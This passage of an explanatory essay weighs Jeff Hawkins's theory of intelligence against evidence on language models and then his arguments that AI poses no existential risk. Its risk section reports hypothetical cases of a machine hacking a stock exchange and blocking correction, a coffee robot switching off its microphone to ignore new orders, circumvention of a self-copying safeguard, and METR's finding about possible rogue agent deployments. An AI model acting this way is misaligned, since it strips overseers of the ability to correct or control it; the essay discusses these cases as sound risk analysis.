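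A model can also predict well without learning the underlying cause. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The transformer's answers for five samples of solar systems implied five different nonsensical laws, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

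When Vafa and colleagues asked networks trained on the board game Othello to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong but still listed the legal next moves correctly. This suggests that next-token prediction rewards a network for learning whatever affects the next token and lets it ignore the rest. But these were small, specialised networks, and the test of actual language models was limited. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received data on five solar systems, with ten known force values per system, and had to fill in the other values without being told that they were forces. The models' answers were mostly poor.

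*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit failure largely to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. When they also limited the network to the last two positions, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999. With a hundred positions, the network instead encoded the shape of the ellipse, which is how Kepler described orbits, and its predictions were better.

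That last result is a problem for Sutskever's argument, because the more accurate predictor had the less fundamental model. It doesn't fully support Hawkins either, since it shows that an ordinary transformer can represent Newtonian force, so deep learning itself is no obstacle. But the transformer did so after the researchers had supplied a coordinate system and restricted which inputs it could use, which is the kind of built-in structure Hawkins says learning needs.

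Sensation is a separate matter. In his essay for Fast Company Middle East, Hawkins wrote that ChatGPT knows only what people have written about cats and cannot imagine how one feels or sounds. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Some questions concerned qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, and others how far people experience it through a given sense or part of the body. The researchers counted the comparisons in which a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other:

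| Kind of quality | Comparisons in which the model matched people |
|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, accounted for all six matches in the last two rows. It improved on GPT-3.5 most for qualities related to vision. Hawkins would predict this pattern, but the models are old, and improving them may not require a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings. The correlation between its arrangement of concepts and the human one rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on similar material in a question-and-answer format hardly carried over to the rating task. The ratings also came from people with bodies, so the model was still learning about touch from human reports.

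### Testing beliefs and making discoveries

In the same essay Hawkins called the discovery of new knowledge "the essence of intelligence and human progress" and said that deep learning models could not do it. He was writing in 2024 about models that mostly read and wrote text. Many models now work as agents that write a program, run it, read the result and try again. Such an agent can check whether its code is fast by timing it, which is a test against something outside the training text, though only on a computer.

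Mathematics provides the clearest counterexample. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs, a separate program scores the results, and the best versions go into the next round. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49.

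The system found a method that people had not already written down, so the general claim that deep learning cannot discover anything new is false. Hawkins could reply, as he did about AlphaFold, that the answer was in some sense already in the data, because the rules of algebra determine which methods work, but the same is true of every theorem a person has proved.

AlphaEvolve's result doesn't refute the narrower claim, because a program can check a way of multiplying matrices without sensors, which it couldn't do for a claim about life on Mars. But the result raises a problem for Hawkins's idea that mathematical thinking is movement through reference frames. Either the AI has something that serves as a reference frame for mathematics, or some new mathematics can be done without one. Hawkins could answer that AlphaEvolve found its result by unintelligent means, trying many programs and keeping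 the ones that scored well. But people also make discoveries by trial and error, and the language models had to propose changes worth trying.

Tests of vision give Hawkins better evidence. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reports that four leading models averaged below 60 per cent on tasks that people find trivial, such as saying whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. A critic like Hawkins would expect models to struggle with roughly this kind of task. But those models date from 2024, and a model that misreads a picture may need better training on pictures more than it needs a body.

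Robotics is a more direct test of Hawkins's view. Monty's developers judged that adapted deep networks fell short in robotics. They were assessing a rival method, and their judgement is now more than a year old, but results in mathematics or text would not overturn it.

### A transformer on every sensor

Burger proposed combining the two approaches. He imagined recording everything his senses took in during a day and training 100,000 small transformers on the recording, one for each patch of skin or retina. He asked whether these transformers could do what the brain's columns do if they were wired together in the same way.

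Ahmad answered that a recording would not be enough, because columns also start movements. If the recording comes from a finger that slid up the side of a cup, it doesn't show what the finger would feel if a transformer moved it left, towards the handle. After the first different action, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Burger suggested turning the movements into tokens as well. Ahmad accepted that this was possible but said the learner would still need an environment, real or simulated, that responds to what it does.

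Reinforcement learning in simulation provides a sensorimotor loop. The network chooses an action, the simulator calculates what the network senses next, and the network adjusts itself to earn more reward. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) describes networks that were trained entirely in simulation and then used to control a physical hand. Hawkins's side can hardly object to the simulator, since Monty was also evaluated in one. So a deep network can learn through a sensorimotor loop, and Ahmad's point is a stronger objection to training on recorded data than to transformers. But the hand's training used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, so it does not answer Hawkins's complaint about data.

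Ahmad also objected that in a transformer, the error in the final prediction drives learning throughout the network, whereas he thinks each neuron in the brain makes its own predictions and learns from them. This difference in mechanism matters to Hawkins's argument only if it improves learning. Fusi treated it as a design problem and wondered whether each artificial column should have its own loss in addition to a shared one.

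The other objection concerned continuous learning, which Burger had set aside to keep his proposal simple. He had earlier recalled an example from Hawkins's first book, in which someone fixes an uneven step on the basement stairs, forgets, and nearly falls the next time down. By the fourth trip, the new step feels normal. A network trained in simulation could learn both versions of the staircase in advance, but if its parameters then stay fixed, it can adjust to a change only through what it keeps in its context or in outside notes. Ahmad thinks it is fundamental to be able to learn on the spot without disturbing other knowledge, and a simulator does not provide that ability.

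## What Hawkins's view implies for AI risk

Hawkins expects people to build truly intelligent machines that think much faster than humans, but he does not expect those machines to threaten human existence. He devoted chapter 11 of *A Thousand Brains* to the question. His reasons come from the same theory as his case against language models. He thinks people who fear that machines will turn on them misunderstand intelligence.

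Hawkins claims that no machine will decide on its own to wipe out or subjugate humanity. But in the book he warns of autonomous weapons deployed by the tens of thousands, and of propaganda and political control. He recommends enforceable international agreements like those on chemical weapons.

### The map and the old brain

Hawkins thinks the neocortex is like a map, which can show a traveller how to reach a town and what lies along the way but has no desire to go there. The neocortex holds a model of the world, while drives come from what he calls the old brain, meaning all the parts outside the neocortex. For example, when hunger starts in the old brain, the neocortex supplies two routes to places that had food before, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it speeds up the heart and releases chemicals that steer the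 neocortex away from the second route.

Hawkins says that designers of an intelligent machine would have to replace some of what the old brain does, including basic movements, safeguards and goals. His example of a safeguard is his own car, which he controls until he is about to hit something, when it brakes by itself. Machines would need goals because robots sent to build on Mars would be useless if they lay in the sun charging their batteries. But the designers would choose those goals and could leave out fear, greed and the desire for dominance.

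In goal misalignment, a machine pursues a goal that harms people, and they cannot stop it. The usual example is a machine that is asked to make as many paper clips as possible and turns all the Earth's resources into paper clips. Hawkins thinks this requires two unlikely things. First, the machine would have to accept the original request and ignore every later one, like a self-driving car that locks its doors and disconnects the brake pedal once it has a destination. Second, it would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transport. People already avoid giving any one person that much power, and he says they should be equally careful with machines.

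Some critics compare humanity to the indigenous peoples who felt secure until invaders arrived with better technology. Hawkins replies that the invaders acted from old-brain drives such as greed. He adds that introduced diseases killed more people than the invaders did directly, and that bacteria and viruses have no intelligence. He considers self-replication a far greater threat than intelligence because things that copy themselves can evolve drives. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that nobody should ever build a self-replicating machine, though he doubted that anyone could, within a hundred years, build a factory that makes whole new factories.

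However, the map comparison covers only one part of the machine. Hawkins's 2025 criterion for intelligence requires a machine to act on the world to reach goals, so a map alone would not qualify. He also allows that a machine might learn some of its goals, as people learn from their society what counts as a good life. Its designers would not have chosen those goals directly.

### Byrnes on the missing motivation system

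Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Hawkins in 2021. He accepts much of Hawkins's view, including the separation of goals from intelligence. But he thinks a useful machine needs some source of motivation, and that Hawkins has not solved the hard part, which is specifying that motivation safely.

Byrnes divides the machine into a part that proposes plans, like the neocortex, and a judge that scores them, like the old brain in the tiger example. Someone has to write the judge's code. If the judge understands the world, it is itself an intelligent system that needs a motivation, so the problem of supplying one recurs. If it is simple, it can't interpret the plans it scores.

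Suppose the robot's goal is to build a habitat on Mars. It needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that the robot doesn't have. A simple judge has no concept of a lubricant, so it has to learn the lubricant's value by working backwards from the habitat. When the robot imagines the oxygen machine making the habitat possible, the judge stores that pattern of activity as good, and later does the same for the gear and the lubricant. Byrnes thinks the human brain has a mechanism like this.

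Byrnes sees two ways for the motivation system to go wrong. First, the code may not express what the designers want. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company and scores plans only by the share price. It makes good business decisions for a year or two, while also learning how to hack the stock exchange and keep anyone from undoing the damage. Second, the stored values can drift away from the scores the code would give the actual results. Byrnes's example is Hawkins himself, whose book approvingly describes how a person's neocortex can thwart the old brain. A machine with the same design might thwart its own motivation system.

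Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine that ignores later requests, and Byrnes also answers that this can happen without anyone designing it. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and its owner comes to ask for tea instead. The robot predicts that if it hears the new order, it will never fetch the coffee. The part of the robot that judges plans still scores them by whether coffee arrives, so the best plan is to switch off the microphone. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. Byrnes credits the idea to Steve Omohundro.

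Byrnes agrees that designers should give the machine a better goal, such as "fetch the coffee unless I tell you otherwise", but he says nobody knows how to install a complex goal precisely. Built-in safeguards have the same weakness, because they would be reliable only if the machine also wanted them to work. A simple module could block the machine from copying its own code, but if the machine wanted to copy itself and was cleverer than the module, it would look for a way around it. One reader suggested judging the machine's plans with a neural network trained to recognise good and bad ones. Byrnes was open to this but did not know what examples would teach the network the right distinction.

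Hawkins could try to avoid the problem by building only the map and letting people ask it questions. Byrnes once liked that idea but came to doubt that such a system would be capable enough. He thinks people choose what to think about based partly on how rewarding they expect it to be. Without reward, a machine might answer questions it can solve immediately but fail to learn strategies for harder ones, such as breaking them into parts or abandoning dead ends. He held this view tentatively. He also expected people to want robots that act, regardless of what was safest.

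Byrnes's argument does not show that a catastrophe is likely. His worst cases need a machine that can outwit the people watching it, and Hawkins doubts that such a machine could gain enough power. But Hawkins's reassurance about goals is incomplete until someone can say what the judge should contain. His example of a braking car doesn't help much, because nobody can define harm to people by what sensors measure, the way engineers can define an obstacle.

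### Harris's objections

Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, pressed Hawkins on the same subject in *The Future of Intelligence*, a 2021 episode of Making Sense. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog post about the episode, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers would not understand what was happening inside them. He thought that with so much complexity, people could stumble into grave danger in countless ways despite their best efforts.

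Hawkins answered that people who worry about AI confuse intelligence with the way humans have treated animals and one another. He expected an intelligent machine to be more like a smart computer. He said people could put bad things into it, just as they could make bad cars, but "we don't do that." The blog's author found this argument weak because it relies on norms that can break down. It also doesn't address Harris's worry about accidents. Hawkins did say he thought about the risk a lot and did not want to do something stupid.

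Soon afterwards he told Lex Fridman that Harris had used the word "intuition", and that this was the crux of their disagreement. Hawkins said he was relying on knowledge of the mechanism he was building, and that he knew what it could not do, just as he knew that a computer cannot decide to add another register (a small internal store) to itself. Fridman objected that engineers understood how Twitter's recommendation algorithm worked but did not foresee what it would do to society once millions of people used it. Hawkins agreed that nobody can predict every use of a computer, but said some things remain impossible unless people go out of their way to make them happen.

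The register is a poor comparison for what Harris feared. A computer's hardware can stay the same while its software does things its designers never imagined. Similarly, knowing how a cortical column learns would not tell anyone what a machine with millions of columns had learned, or what plans it would find to reach a goal.

### How fast a machine could learn

Hawkins also argues against an intelligence explosion, the scenario in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, at ever shorter intervals. He accepts that silicon could run almost a million times faster than neurons, but argues that a machine has to learn about the world, and that most learning is limited by how long observations and experiments take. Astronomers had to build a new kind of telescope and collect data for years to find out about planets around other stars. An artificial neuroscientist would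 still have to wait while someone trained the rats. Robots on Mars could not drill through metal faster than people do, so Hawkins guesses that they might prepare the planet several times faster than humans, but not a million times faster.

Hawkins makes exceptions for mathematics and for programs that explore the internet, where learning could be very fast. In other areas, he says, building a machine with reference frames gives it the ability to learn but no knowledge, and no setting can be adjusted to increase its knowledge.

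Two of his other claims weaken this argument. In the previous chapter he says that people could train one robot for years and then copy what it had learned into a dozen others. Each robot would still learn only as fast as it could observe the world, but the knowledge could spread almost at once. He also holds that brains learn from far less experience than deep networks do. If so, a better design lets a machine learn more from the same observations, and a machine that improved the design would have found something close to a knob for turning up intelligence.

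Hawkins also calls superhuman intelligence impossible, but he defines it as a machine that surpasses people at every task. He reasons that whoever makes an experimental discovery will know about it first, so unless machines replace all the scientists, some human will always know something the machines don't. But a machine would only need to be better than people at designing AI to start an intelligence explosion.

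Hawkins's argument about speed also applies poorly to AI research. Researchers do most of it in software, so they need few physical experiments and do not have to wait for telescopes or laboratory animals. They do need computer time, and Hawkins noted that his own team's simulations take days to run. But he has not shown that the physical world will limit the research itself, though it may limit what faster research leads to.

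### Language models and harm

If Hawkins is right that language models cannot become intelligent, then forecasts that scaling them will produce superintelligence are wrong in his sense of intelligence. But many forecasters use "superintelligence" to mean only AI that outperforms people at most tasks. To refute them, Hawkins would have to show that language models' performance will stall before reaching that level.

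AI can cause harm without meeting Hawkins's definition of intelligence. He wrote in 2021 that people were already using AI, which he did not consider intelligent, to track others, influence elections and spread propaganda. He expected these abuses to get worse once machines were truly intelligent.

People chose the aims in all these cases, so his claim that machines will not develop harmful aims by themselves has to be tested with different evidence. *Progress Report* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, summarises a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. METR has also investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers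 share models.

A plausible motive is weaker evidence than an actual attempt to escape control. But if METR is right, its finding is a problem for the map argument, since nobody gave these systems an old brain or set out to make them want to escape control. Hawkins could say that their developers put the motive there through training. He could then keep his claim that motives have to come from somewhere, but he would have to accept that people can create them by accident, as Byrnes feared.

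### Billions of columns

The question of goals becomes harder if Hawkins's own programme succeeds. On The Jim Rutt Show, he predicted that machines built on the brain's principles would be extremely capable, fast and strong, and that they would act in the world rather than sit in a server. In the book, he saw no obvious limit to the size of an artificial neocortex, though he did not know what it would gain from having 150 million columns, a thousand times the human number.

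Subutai Ahmad was more definite in the 2026 Microsoft Research episode. Doug Burger asked him what would happen if someone attached an efficient artificial cortical column to every sensor in the world and wired billions of these columns together. Ahmad said the result could be far more intelligent than anything else on the planet, as long as the columns faithfully copied biological ones and could also suggest movements. He thought people would eventually build superintelligent systems this way, though they would first have to rethink the learning algorithms and perhaps the hardware.

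Hawkins's theory gives a reason to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, but it also describes another route, a machine based on the brain. That machine would have abilities he says language models lack, such as continuous learning and skill with physical tools, which would make a mistake in its goals more dangerous. Someone would still have to write the judge, and Ahmad did not discuss how.

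### Heirs to human knowledge

In the last part of the book, which includes a chapter called "Estate Planning for Humanity", Hawkins discusses what might outlast the species. He told Jim Rutt that people had encouraged him to leave this material out, but that he considers it the best part. He values humanity's knowledge more than its genes, and he thinks preserving one can conflict with preserving the other, though people could try to do both.

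Hawkins compared intelligent machines to children in his conversation with Fridman, because children carry on what their parents knew without being copies of them. He said the machines could travel through the galaxy, which he doubts humans will ever do. He does not want humanity to die out, but he said that if he and Fridman were the last two people on Earth, he would feel better knowing that machines had left with everything people had learned. Otherwise humanity might be forgotten, as the dinosaurs would have been if people had not found their bones.

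This hope is hard to reconcile with his reassurance about control, which rests partly on the claims that a machine need not care whether it survives and that its owners can give it new orders. A machine that carried human knowledge to another star would have to protect that knowledge for thousands of years, with nobody nearby to correct it. It would probably also have to repair and replace its own parts, which comes close to the self-replication he says people should never build. After humanity was gone, it would have only the goals that people had managed to give it.
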